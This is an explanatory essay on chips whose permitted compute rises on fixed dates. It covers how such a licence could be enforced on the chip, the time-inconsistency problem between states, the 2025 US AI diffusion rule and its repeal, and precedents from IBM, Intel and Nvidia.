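# Scheduled unlocking of AI chips: licences that raise permitted compute on set dates

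## Chips that need permission to run

An AI chip is a data-centre processor, such as Nvidia's H100, made for training and running AI models. Manufacturers can build such a chip so that it works, or works at full capacity, only while it holds a valid operating licence, a small signed file that the chip checks much as a computer checks the activation key of a paid program. Most people who have proposed operating licences want to use them to switch chips off. With a scheduled unlock, the chip instead leaves the factory with a limit on its capacity or its uses, and the limit rises on dates fixed in advance, so that a country or company under restriction does not have to trust anyone who would gain from delay. There is no public record of a scheduled unlock running on AI chips. However, many of the parts it would need are already inside an H100, and the easiest way to explain them is to follow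 one chip as it starts up.

### From power-on to the first computation

These chips rely mainly on digital signatures. The signer keeps one number secret, the signing key, and hands out a matching number, the public key. The signer uses the signing key to compute a signature for a file, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature belongs to that file. The check fails if even one bit of the file changes. No one has a practical way to work out the signing key from the public key, so a hostile owner can hold a chip for years and learn nothing useful from the public key inside it.

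When an operator switches on an H100, the chip first runs code stored in read-only memory, which updates cannot change. This code checks the firmware of a small security processor. Firmware is the built-in software that starts and controls a chip, and unlike the circuits, the manufacturer can update it after sale. The security processor starts only if its firmware carries a signature that traces back to Nvidia's root key, the highest-ranking key used to verify which firmware may run on the chip.

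According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the H100, the driver (Nvidia's software on the host computer) then passes the next piece of firmware and its signature to the security processor. The security processor copies the piece, checks it and lets it start. That piece then loads the large program that manages the chip's resources, and checks it before handing over to it. This chain of checks is called secure boot. Once the firmware has loaded, the hardware blocks any change to it until the next reset, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) in Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*.

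The later firmware usually comes bundled with the driver. Nvidia signs each new version, and whoever runs the machine installs it.

A signature does not expire, so if Nvidia finds a flaw in its firmware and signs a repaired version, the flawed version still passes the check and an attacker can reinstall it. Chip makers prevent this with a version counter, a number in the chip that can only rise. They often build it from fuses, which are bits of on-chip memory that can be set, or "burned", once and never reset. Nvidia's *Ratcheting*, documentation for the company's automotive chips, says that firmware starts only if its version number is at or above the counter. If the number is above the counter, the chip should burn more fuses to catch up. Nvidia burns some of these fuses on the production line, and later software cannot change them. Others can be burned in the field, one per increase, so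 a bank of 32 allows 32 increases over the life of the chip. For data-centre machines that use Nvidia's security features with H100-generation firmware 1.8.0 or later, the company's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* rules out a return to version 1.7.1 or earlier.

The version counter can both help and undermine a promise about the future. It stops an owner from going back to firmware with a known flaw, but it would also block a return to earlier firmware that had more generous terms.

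By now the chip is running genuine firmware, and attestation lets outsiders verify this. The chip produces a signed report on its own state, such as its firmware version. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a different secret key into each chip's fuses. The chip derives the key that signs the report from this secret and measurements of the firmware it has loaded. The report holds 64 records, each with a short digest that changes if the firmware or setting it covers changes at all. Software on the user's side follows a chain of five certificates up to Nvidia's own, checks with an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of them, and compares the 64 records with reference values that Nvidia supplies. If all these checks pass, the user can switch the chip to its ready state, and the first computation begins. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026)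 reports that attestation also leads back to the manufacturer on Blackwell, the generation after the H100's.

Nvidia built this last gate for confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data from the company that owns the machine. The customer checks the report and then opens the gate. An operating licence would put a similar gate in a similar place, but someone other than the customer would decide whether to open it.

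### What an operating licence is for

An operating licence is data that the chip reads. It is separate from the export licence these chips already need, which is a government's legal permission to ship them abroad and is not stored on the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the report of a workshop of hardware and policy researchers, describes how an operating licence would work. The licence sets an allowance of work, and a meter on the chip counts the work done. When the allowance runs out, a throttle shuts the chip down or slows it until the operator supplies a new licence. The meter could count arithmetic operations, memory transfers, energy or clock cycles. Clock cycles are a good candidate because they are easy to count, are hard to falsify, and track the amount of training work fairly well.

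Most of the defences against cheating are simple. The chip stores the issuer's public key in memory that nobody can rewrite, so a forged licence fails the signature check. Each licence names one chip, so a copy won't work on another. It also carries a serial number, and the chip rejects any number lower than the last one used. In some designs, the chip includes a nonce, a number used only once, in each request, so that the response is valid only for that request. None of this needs a network connection. An operator could carry the licence file to the chip on a memory stick, which is why such designs are usually called offline licensing. O'Gara and colleagues point out that offline licensing is closely related to secure boot, which is already an extreme throttle because the chip does not start at all without a valid signature.

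Much of the idea's appeal came from the problem of smuggling. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but officials cannot reliably find out who has a chip once it has left the country. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a reported case involving 2,400 chips. The smuggler created a shell company in Malaysia, which bought the chips from a reseller. The smuggler then put them in a nearby data centre to deceive inspectors before sending them to China. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to create, while an investigation can take years. If the chips had needed fresh licences, they would have stopped running once their existing allowance ran out.

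Another use came from arms-control thinking. States that agree to limit AI development would want some assurance that the others are complying, and a chip that stops running without permission provides it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight detailed sets of proposals for verifying and enforcing international AI agreements. Three include offline licensing through firmware, and four include kill-switches.

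### The 2024 proposal and its prospects in 2026

*Secure, Governable Chips* (CNAS, January 2024), by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, is the fullest early case for licences on AI chips. They proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would stop the chip from running unless its firmware was valid and up to date and, where the rules required an operating licence, that licence was current. The manufacturer or a regulator would renew the licence periodically. They argued that much of the necessary technology was already on the market, but companies had built it for customers who want the protection to work, while a licence has to work even if the chip's owner tries to defeat it.

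How secure the lock must be depends on who owns the chips, and CNAS distinguished three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious not to get caught. In a covertly adversarial setting, they spend substantial sums but still want to stay hidden. In an openly adversarial setting, they spend heavily and do not mind being discovered. A cloud company under domestic regulation might fall into the first setting, and a government that has decided to break a treaty into the third. Designers of a scheduled unlock aimed at a rival state have to plan for open attacks, although the benefit of breaking the lock shrinks as the unlock date approaches, because the owner can get the same capacity by waiting.

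CNAS estimated that the necessary hardening would take leading firms at least 18 months of involved technical work, and up to 4 years. It suggested starting with licences delivered by firmware update, then moving to chips on which tampering leaves visible traces, and later to chips that resist tampering well enough to make inspections less necessary.

More than two years on, little of this had reached the prototype stage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 mechanisms and rated each as "currently deployable", "near-term", "requires R&D" or "speculative". It rated hardware off-switches, remote disablement and hardware-enforced licensing as "requires R&D", meaning technically plausible but without a working prototype. It gave a rating of "speculative" to schemes in which several governments must sign before a chip will act, and "near-term" to commercial attestation,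 which is already sold.

These ratings are probably a little pessimistic. Ansari worked from published literature and took the more conservative figure wherever sources disagreed, and some of the review was already out of date. It describes confidential computing on AI chips as limited to one chip at a time, but in August 2025 Nertney and Mandakolathur had described a Blackwell mode that protects up to eight chips and the links between them. Eight is still far fewer than the thousands in a large training cluster. The review takes its timing from CNAS, which estimated 18 months to 4 years, plus a further 4 years for the new chips to become widespread, so it isn't an independent check. Counted from the review's date of April 2026, that gives a range of late 2031 to spring 2034. A schedule that relies on purpose-built hardware could hardly cover earlier dates, though one that relies on firmware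 might, with weaker security.

### Promises that someone will want to break

Suppose country A leads in AI and sells country B chips that run at half capacity until 1 January 2030 and at full capacity afterwards. In return, B opens its data centres to inspectors. By 2030, A has already had several years of B's cooperation, and keeping the chips at half capacity for longer would protect A's lead. A may also have a new government that never liked the deal. B can foresee this in advance, so it discounts the promise or rejects the deal, even if both countries would have been better off with the deal and the promise kept. Economists call this time inconsistency. It also applies to companies, since a leading developer with influence over the rules benefits from keeping its rivals under them for longer.

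The literature on operating licences raises the same problem in a different way. Ansari objects to remote disablement mainly on political grounds, because it concentrates leverage in a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, and importing states will resist that. The review also warns that incumbent AI firms could capture whatever body controls access to computing power. Both points concern the power to switch chips off, but the power to withhold a promised increase is much the same and less noticeable.

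CNAS did propose one promise about later access, in which the US Commerce Department would commit to easier export rules for chip firms that built in the security features. But that commitment would depend on the department keeping its word, and a later administration could decide differently. CNAS also valued on-chip mechanisms because a government could change export rules with a simple software update. That helps a government respond to threats it did not foresee, but it gives buyers reason to worry that the rules will change after they buy.

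A scheduled unlock addresses this by building the promise into the chip at the time of sale, while A still wants the deal. But if A learns in 2029 that full capacity in B's hands would be dangerous, it may be unable to delay the unlock. Whether A should accept that risk depends on how likely such a discovery is and how badly A needs B's agreement now.

Whether the chip itself guarantees the promised increase in capacity depends on what happens if nobody acts. A fail-closed chip loses capacity in that case. Ansari cites a design from the research organisation RAND in which a chip drops to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence expires. Country B's chips would instead be fail-open, meaning they gain capacity if nobody acts, if they shipped with the limit and the unlock date built in. They would then go to full capacity on 1 January 2030 without any action by A.

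With a fail-closed chip, keeping a promise of more capacity means continuing to sign larger licences, and the party that signs them has a motive to stall. That party can break the promise without making any decision, through a backlog or a review that never quite finishes. With a fail-open chip, A can break the promise only by writing stricter firmware, getting it signed and having it installed on machines whose owners do not want it, which is hard to pass off as an oversight. The CNAS module would weaken this protection because the chip would not run on outdated firmware, so its owner would have to install the update to keep using it.

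Fail-open designs also have drawbacks, because a smuggled chip reaches full capacity on the same day as a legal one, and a chip with a wrong or falsified date reaches it early. People who worry mainly about smuggling have good reason to prefer fail-closed designs, and they have done most of the design work.

Four questions bring out how much a dated promise is worth:

1. Who signs? If the answer is a party that gains from delay, it matters a great deal whether that party has already signed or has yet to.
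2. What tells the chip the date? A chip without power does not count the days, and any outside source of time belongs to somebody.
3. What happens if nobody acts?
4. Who can change the firmware? A new version can rewrite the answers to the other three.

When an H100 starts up as described above, it runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The date does not affect this check, and a chip that is left alone keeps working as before.

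## The 2025 US timetable for chip exports

In January 2025 the US government published a timetable much like the one country B would want, with quarterly dates and rising amounts of permitted computing power. It was a regulation called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually known as the diffusion rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which grants export licences within the Commerce Department, issued it a week before the Biden administration left office. The rule limited how many chips a country or company could import. Nothing in the chips enforced it, so each chip could run at full capacity from the day it arrived.

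### Tiers, caps and the unit behind them

The rule required an export licence for advanced AI chips sent anywhere in the world and sorted destinations into three tiers. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the text, lists 18 allies, including Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom and Taiwan. BIS would normally approve applications for these countries, and many of their companies would not have to apply. Applications for China, Macau and the other places under a US arms embargo faced a presumption of denial. For every other country, BIS would normally approve applications until the country reached a cap, and refuse them after that.

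BIS set the caps in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of a chip's peak speed. TPP is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800 (989 × 16). It is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same result. TPP doesn't measure memory, so the H200, a later version of the H100 with more and faster memory, has the same score.

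Each country in the middle tier had a cap of 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Only chips licensed from 2025 onwards counted towards it. The cap did not rise over time, but a government that gave the US government assurances about security and export controls could have it doubled. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no export licence and did not count towards the cap, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

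The dated increases were for companies. A data-centre owner in the middle tier could apply to become a "national validated end user", and BIS would then give it an allocation of its own, separate from the country's cap. The rule set out how that allocation would grow:

| Quarter | Permitted TPP per company, per country | Equivalent in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 Q1 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025 Q2 | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
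| 2025 Q3 | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025 Q4 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026 Q1 | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
| 2026 Q2 | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026 Q3 | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| 2026 Q4 | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027 Q1–Q4 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The rule gives only the TPP figures. The White House described the final allocation as 320,000 advanced chips, and 5,064,000,000 ÷ 320,000 = 15,825 TPP per chip, which matches an H100. For the last quarter of 2026, the same conversion gives 4,272,750,000 ÷ 15,825 = 270,000 chips. Every other row also gives a round number, so BIS very probably planned the schedule in chips and then converted it to TPP.

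The figures are running totals. A company with 220,000 chips in September 2026 could add 50,000 in October, plus replacements for any that had failed. A faster chip used up more of the allocation, so a company buying newer models would have reached the limit with fewer chips.

Big cloud companies from the United States and the 18 allies could apply for a different status, which set limits by percentage instead of by date. They could put up to 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside the allied countries, and up to 7 per cent in any one non-allied country. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States.

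### How automatic the increases were

Companies approved by BIS no longer needed an export licence for each shipment. Their allocations rose on the first day of the quarter even if BIS did nothing, so the schedule was fail-open in that respect. Everyone could tell the date from an ordinary calendar.

To get and keep approval, a company had to meet federal security standards for its data centres, cut its dependence on Chinese chips and network equipment, and report its chips to BIS twice a year. Its application had to explain how it could show that the chips were still in the right country, for example by timing their replies to nearby servers. (The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require a location check on the chips themselves.) BIS could revoke a company's status if the company broke the conditions or if either government ended the agreement between the two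 countries.

The schedule also stopped at the end of 2027. BIS said in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that it wanted to give industry predictability through a "three-year roadmap", but it declined to name figures for later years because security needs, geopolitics and the industry were changing. The rule's preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cites the statute behind the rule, under which export rules should be "predictable" and also have "the flexibility to be adapted".

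### Dropped in May 2025, repealed in November 2026

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the Commerce Department said in a press release that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", as quoted in Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, and promised a much simpler one. The schedule of company allocations was then halfway through its second quarter.

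The press release did not repeal the diffusion rule. Its web version said that Commerce had "announced" a rescission, while the PDF said "initiated". Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, to look into the rescission. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision dated 12 May 2026, the GAO found that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect and that the refusal to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress before acting on it.

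The law firm Pillsbury (2026) advised exporters to keep checking their sales against a rule that nobody was enforcing, because the government has five years to bring a case. A company that relied on the press release was therefore trusting another promise that a later administration could withdraw.

BIS sent a replacement for the diffusion rule to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). It published a repeal on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after the press release. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule removes most of the diffusion rule but keeps the worldwide reach of US controls over foreign-made chips and an exemption for chip manufacturing. Gayed's *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion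 Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), written for investors, lists the country caps and company allocations among the deletions.

### H200 sales to China

Between the press release and the repeal, BIS loosened its policy towards China, which had been in the most restricted tier. President Trump announced in December 2025 that the United States would allow sales of the H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X in return for a 25 per cent fee. On 15 January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review.

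The new policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000, according to JD Supra (2026). The buyer must have procedures for screening its customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they leave. The change applies only to exports from the United States, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). BIS still presumes it will refuse shipments to China from anywhere else.

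For a Chinese buyer, this was a real improvement, but it came without a promise. The policy has no schedule for raising the 21,000 ceiling, and every sale depends on a fresh decision by BIS, so if BIS does nothing, no chips move. In the press release from BIS (2026), Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology", which commits the bureau to nothing in particular. (Beijing had its own doubts about American chips.)

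Later changes in 2026 mostly tightened the controls. On 31 May, BIS confirmed that sellers need an export licence to send advanced AI chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even one based outside China. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that officials disputed whether such buyers had ever had a loophole.

The November rule goes further by requiring an export licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies. It also requires a licence for chips going anywhere in the world if the seller knows the chips will be used in a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to companies based in China or another embargoed country.

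That second requirement reversed part of a long-standing policy. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power over the internet, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Data centres that already rent computing power above the threshold to such companies now have 90 days to get an export licence if they want to continue, or they risk restrictions on future purchases. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's announcement (2026), so BIS may not have been its main author.

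### What it took to cancel the schedule

A company in Brazil that planned in January 2025 to have 270,000 chips by the end of 2026 would have needed BIS to approve it and then keep the schedule unchanged for almost two years. No contract required BIS to keep the schedule, and no other government had to agree to a change. New officials who disliked the rule could stop it with a press release, without making any technical change. The formal repeal took much longer, but in the meantime the schedule was no use to a company that needed BIS to apply it. GAO found that the rights and obligations in the rule "no longer function in practice".

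However, when Commerce stopped enforcing the schedule, it also stopped enforcing the caps, so many buyers probably found chips easier to get. The episode is good evidence that a government can easily cancel a legal timetable, but weak evidence that it will do so to hold a rival back. The November rule is closer to what country B would fear, because buyers in five countries now need export licences and can no longer use the old allocations to judge how much they can expect to get.

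BIS could have built the same schedule into the chips. An approved company would have received all 320,000 at the start, each limited to one-eighth of its capacity, which gives the same total compute as 40,000 chips at full capacity. The limit would have risen every quarter until the chips reached full capacity in January 2027. To cancel the schedule in May 2025, officials would have had to get stricter firmware onto the chips against their owners' wishes.

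That extra security would have had drawbacks for both sides. The company would have had to buy and house 320,000 chips that sat mostly idle while they aged. The United States would have sent eight times as much computing power abroad in the first quarter, and anyone who broke the lock would have had the 2027 allocation two years early.

### Should a government be free to correct a bad rule?

The ease of cancellation was arguably a virtue. The officials who took over in 2025 thought the diffusion rule was badly wrong, and American companies and allied governments had protested it. The outgoing administration had issued it as an interim final rule, so it took legal effect before the public had finished commenting. If the schedule had been locked into hardware, the chip policy would have stayed in place even after voters replaced the government that made it. AI was also changing quickly, and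 BIS itself had planned to review the country caps every year.

I think this argument is right about the diffusion rule, but it doesn't carry over fully to scheduled unlocks.

The main complaint in 2025 was that the rule was too strict. A government can loosen a rule like this without breaking a promise, because a buyer who was expecting 60,000 chips will not object to an offer of more. A commitment therefore only has to rule out tightening the limits.

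Those corrections are sometimes the important ones. BIS justified the new requirements for Malaysia and the other four countries by citing the risk that chips sent there would end up in China. If the United States had irrevocably promised those countries a rising supply, it would have had to accept that risk or find another way to reduce it, such as more inspections.

What the other side has given in return also matters. Most countries in the middle tier had given nothing for their basic cap, so they had little claim to keep it. But Country B will have accepted years of inspections, and it cannot take back what the inspectors have learned. If A can still correct its side of the bargain at that point, B bears the whole loss when A changes its mind. A could limit its own risk by promising only a few steps at a time, each in exchange for a further period of inspections, much as BIS gave figures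 up to 2027 and left 2028 blank.

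## Processors unlocked after sale by IBM, Intel and Nvidia

Computer makers sometimes sell hardware with part of its capacity switched off and switch it on later. IBM has done this with whole processors in its large servers, and Intel did it with special-purpose circuits inside its Xeon server chips. Nvidia slowed some of its graphics cards for one kind of work in 2021 and restored their full speed in 2022. None of the three promised an increase on a set date, but they faced many of the practical problems that a scheduled unlock would raise. Country B would also have to plan for a supplier losing interest while customers still own the restricted hardware, as happened with both Intel and Nvidia.

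### IBM: codes that work on one machine

IBM ships some servers with more processor cores than the customer has paid for. The extra cores do nothing until the customer activates them. IBM calls this Capacity on Demand. It suits customers whose workload may grow, because they can add capacity without waiting for parts. They also don't have to restart the server, according to IBM's *Power Systems Capacity on Demand* (2017).

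When a customer orders a permanent activation, IBM uses the order record and data identifying the customer's server to generate one or more codes for that server. It then posts the codes on a website, usually within one business day, and the customer looks them up by system type and serial number, according to IBM's *Capacity Upgrade on Demand activation codes* (2015). IBM doesn't have to guard the codes closely, because they don't work on any other machine.

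After the customer enters a permanent code, IBM is involved again only if the customer contacts it to move the activation to another server. The first server then loses the capacity that the second one gains.

IBM offered three kinds of temporary activation on its Power servers: a free trial of 30 powered-on days, "elastic" capacity that customers activated for a chosen number of days, and "utility" capacity that the server added automatically during short peaks and measured by the minute.

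IBM packages temporary mainframe capacity in "records", which state how much the customer may switch on and for how long. In slides for mainframe customers, IBM (2012) describes a type of record called Capacity Backup, which lets one machine take over when a disaster knocks out another. In one example, a machine goes from nine active processors to fourteen. The customer can use the extra processors for up to 90 days in a real emergency, with two days' grace, and can also run ten-day tests. The record lasts between one and five years. A similar record covers planned events, such as moving a data centre, and allows three days of use. Under a third type, customers rent processors by the day when demand is high.

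Capacity Backup is like a scheduled unlock in that the permission can be in the machine before it is needed, but the trigger is a disaster instead of a date. On the mainframes IBM was selling in 2012, it could load up to four temporary records at the factory, so customers did not have to wait for IBM to issue anything when a disaster happened.

The machine enforced the time limits, but IBM relied on a contract term to ensure that customers used backup capacity only to replace capacity lost elsewhere in the business. Relying on a contract is reasonable when the customer is a company that IBM can sue. Country A could not rely on contracts to the same extent.

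#### What happens at the deadline

Temporary records are fail-closed, meaning the extra processors switch off at the deadline if nobody renews. But IBM took care not to disrupt customers' work. According to the slides, the machine will not remove a processor that a customer has dedicated to one task, or the last processor of its type. If it cannot remove all the extra capacity, it removes none and checks again every 24 hours. IBM treated customers more harshly on its older z9 mainframes, reducing the machine's capacity when they went over the terms.

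This leniency gives IBM's customers a few days of unpaid use. A lock on AI chips would need to be stricter, because an owner who knew the chip would not interrupt a dedicated job could always keep one running. A scheduled unlock avoids this problem because no job has to stop when the date arrives.

IBM also restricted its own later changes. Customers could top up a record while it was in use, for example by buying more tests or more days, but "Negative updates to these limits are not allowed", according to the slides. This note may apply only to the prepaid and postpaid allowances listed just above it. Even so, it is a commercial example of a loosening-only rule, in which an update can add to a permission but not reduce it.

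Customers could also pay for rented capacity before or after using it, and this affected how long the permission lasted. Prepaid allowances did not expire. A customer who bought 86 extra units of capacity for 300 days received 86 × 300 = 25,800 tokens to use at any time. A postpaid record expired after 180 days, which limited the charges a customer could build up before paying. Country B, which accepts inspections in advance, is more like the prepaid customer and has good reason to ask for a permission that doesn't need renewing.

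Some dormant cores start working without a code. If an active core on a Power server is about to fail, the server can switch on a dormant one in its place, and the customer doesn't need to buy anything. The replacement only keeps capacity where it was, so IBM gives the customer little extra. But IBM built the rule into the machine in advance, so the server acts when the condition is met and IBM does not have to approve each case, which is how country B would want its unlock to work.

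#### Two ways to count the time

Mainframe records expire on a calendar date. The machine makes the extra capacity unavailable at 23:59 GMT on that day, wherever the machine is and whether or not the customer has ever used the record. Warnings start at least five days earlier. IBM counts the life of a record from the order date, so it adds 47 days to records ordered with a new machine to allow for delivery and installation.

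IBM's Power servers use a different method for utility capacity. The customer must first enter an enablement code, and IBM's *Utility Capacity on Demand enablement code* (2017) says the code is valid for 365 powered-on days. A server switched off half the time would therefore take two years to use up one code. During the code's last 30 days, the management console displays reminders. The customer then returns to IBM's website, accepts the terms for another year and receives a new code.

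A calendar date is easier to promise and to check. If country A sells country B chips that unlock on 1 January 2030, both governments know when that is, and all the chips unlock together. But each chip needs a trustworthy source of the date, which is hard to provide. Country B would gain from a clock that runs fast, whereas an IBM customer with an expiring record would gain from one that runs slow.

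If the schedule counts powered-on time, the chip needs only a counter that survives a loss of power. Suppose that A promises full capacity after 1,095 powered-on days, or three years of continuous use. If repairs and power cuts keep B's chips off for 10 per cent of the time, they will take 1,095 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1,217 days to unlock, about four months longer. Chips from later shipments will unlock later, and a chip in a warehouse will make no progress. B could reasonably complain, especially if A controlled the supply of spare parts. A might like the arrangement, because a hoarded or smuggled chip would have to run at reduced capacity for the full period before it unlocked.

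### Intel On Demand

Intel applied the idea to features inside a single processor. Its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon chips contain circuits that speed up particular jobs, such as encrypting data, compressing it or searching a database. On some models, Intel left these circuits switched off unless the customer paid for them. It first called the scheme Software Defined Silicon and later Intel On Demand.

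Intel's customers could buy a permanent activation, with the server or afterwards, or pay according to use. The permanent version is closer to what a scheduled unlock needs, and Intel published a good deal about how it worked.

#### From purchase to working feature

Intel needed the Linux operating system to pass licences to its chips, so it publicly contributed software to do this. Box (2022) submitted the first version for Intel in *Intel Software Defined Silicon*, which sets out the steps.

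First, the operator writes a key certificate to a small area of memory on the chip that keeps its contents without power. The chip uses this certificate to check later licences, and checks the certificate itself so that owners cannot simply install their own key. The operator then sends the chip an activation payload, a file that names the features to switch on. The Linux kernel documentation (2022) says the hardware checks this file against the certificate and, if the check succeeds, updates the processor's configuration. The feature becomes fully active after the operator turns the power off and on again (a cold reboot).

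None of this requires a network connection, because both items are files. With On Demand, a major manufacturer therefore built offline licensing into server processors and sold it to ordinary customers.

According to the documents Intel (2022) published with the software, the chip stores licences, each with its own identifier and the inventory number of one processor, so it would fail on any other. Each licence also lists the features and records whether the customer bought a one-time or a metered upgrade. The memory holds a digest of a key belonging to the OEM, the company that built the server. A counter records the number of licences and can only increase.

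Permissions could shrink even as the count rises, because each licence also has a marker for whether it is valid. The chip could keep a licence stored but stop applying it.

The licence has no field for a start date, but chips with metering also counted the time they had been powered on, by default in seconds. The counter was 32 bits long, enough for about 136 years. Intel never linked the licence to this counter. In principle it could have added a rule such as "switch this feature on after 95 million seconds", or about three years. The licence format had room for one, in spare space that the signature covered and the firmware ignored. The change would have required new firmware, and its security would have depended on how hard it was for an owner to push the counter forward.

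The memory would also have constrained a long schedule, because it could run out of space and could take only a limited number of updates. The chip raised flags when it had used 50, 75 and 90 per cent of those updates. The 2025 export timetable had eight increases between its first quarter and January 2027. A designer who copied it could issue eight licences per chip, but it would be safer to put all eight dates in one licence and write it once, before the chip leaves the factory, so that A has nothing to withhold later.

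Intel's chips could give an outsider a signed digest of their stored licences through attestation. In a deal between A and B, inspectors could use such a digest to check that the chips still had the agreed schedule. They would also need to know that the firmware was enforcing it.

#### The buyer's side

Lenovo Press (2023) presented On Demand as a new licensing offer in August 2023. Lenovo's *Using Intel on Demand* (2024) describes the activation process. After placing an order, the customer received an authorisation code by email. The customer then read the inventory number from the processor and entered the number, the code and details of the server on Lenovo's website. The website generated an activation key for that processor. The customer downloaded the key, installed it and switched the server off and on. Customers with more than one key had to install them in the order in which Lenovo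 had issued them.

Customers could download a lost key again. But if a processor failed, its key would not work on the replacement because it was tied to the original chip. The customer had to enter both chips' inventory numbers on Lenovo's website to get a new key. A "permanent" activation therefore lasted only as long as the original processor, and renewing it on a replacement required the website to be running and someone to be willing to issue keys.

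This would matter more in a large AI data centre, where some chips fail every month. If each of country B's licences names one chip, B will need new licences for the replacements, and the party that signs them will regularly have chances to stall. Country A could reduce the problem by shipping spare chips at the start with the same schedule already installed.

#### How the programme ended

Intel had tried a similar scheme before, called the Intel Upgrade Service. Around 2010, buyers of a cheap Pentium processor could buy a code that unlocked extra memory on the chip and a feature that let each core handle two tasks at once. According to BestHub, Intel later extended the service to three more processors, raising their clock speeds by 16 to 23 per cent, and ended the desktop programme in 2011 after little interest. TechRadar's *'Widely panned' is an understatement! Intel kills pay-as-you-go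 hardware upgrades* describes a hostile reaction from the press and enthusiasts.

On Demand was aimed at businesses, but many also objected that they were paying twice for circuits they already owned. TechRadar reports that large cloud companies, which are also some of the biggest buyers of AI chips, showed little interest. Their objection was to the fee, though, and a scheduled unlock need not involve one. Buyers would be more likely to ask for a lower price on a chip that runs at half capacity for several years.

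Intel never formally announced the end of On Demand. On 10 November 2025, according to TechSpot, it archived the public repository of the programme's documents, so nobody can add to it. It also took down most of the related web pages, though Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* notes that some old PDFs remained. Killian's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* points out that the newer Xeon 6 processors lack On Demand.

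Customers who had already activated a feature permanently will probably keep it. The chip stores the licence in its own memory, so closing a repository does not affect it, and the one-time licence has no expiry date.

Customers who had not yet activated a feature, or who need to move one to a new processor, need a new key, and it is less clear whether they can get one. Lenovo still had instructions for requesting keys online in June 2026, but instructions can stay up long after a service closes. Intel and its partners do not appear to have announced whether they still issue keys, or for how long they will. Killian expected support to stop eventually and hoped that someone would find a way to break the lock by then.

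This is a bad position for a buyer, and it came about without any hostility. Intel had nothing to gain by stranding its customers, and may not have done so. It stopped pursuing the licensing scheme a little over two years after Lenovo began selling the licences, and many schedules that country B might want would run for longer than that.

### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia's restriction, by contrast, was meant to keep graphics cards available to video-game players, its traditional customers. In 2020 and 2021, people were buying up the cards to mine ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid them for doing large numbers of calculations, and players could not find any in the shops. In 2021 Nvidia introduced a limiter called Lite Hash Rate, which detected ethereum mining and slowed the card down, in some cases to about half speed, but did not affect games. Nvidia started with the RTX 3060 and then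 extended the limiter to other models.

The limiter was supposed to be very hard to remove, because it was spread across hardware and software. It did not hold up well. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) recounts that Nvidia accidentally released drivers without it early on. The company withdrew them, but miners already had copies. Outside developers then wrote mining software that got around the limiter on other cards. (Thieves also stole signing certificates from Nvidia in 2022, which is a separate kind of failure.)

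For a scheduled unlock, the mistaken release may be the more worrying of the two. Even a lock with sound cryptography can fail if the manufacturer signs the wrong file. Owners who benefit from that file will keep it, and the manufacturer cannot easily recall it. A version counter blocks the file only after the chip has installed a newer one, which these owners have good reason to avoid.

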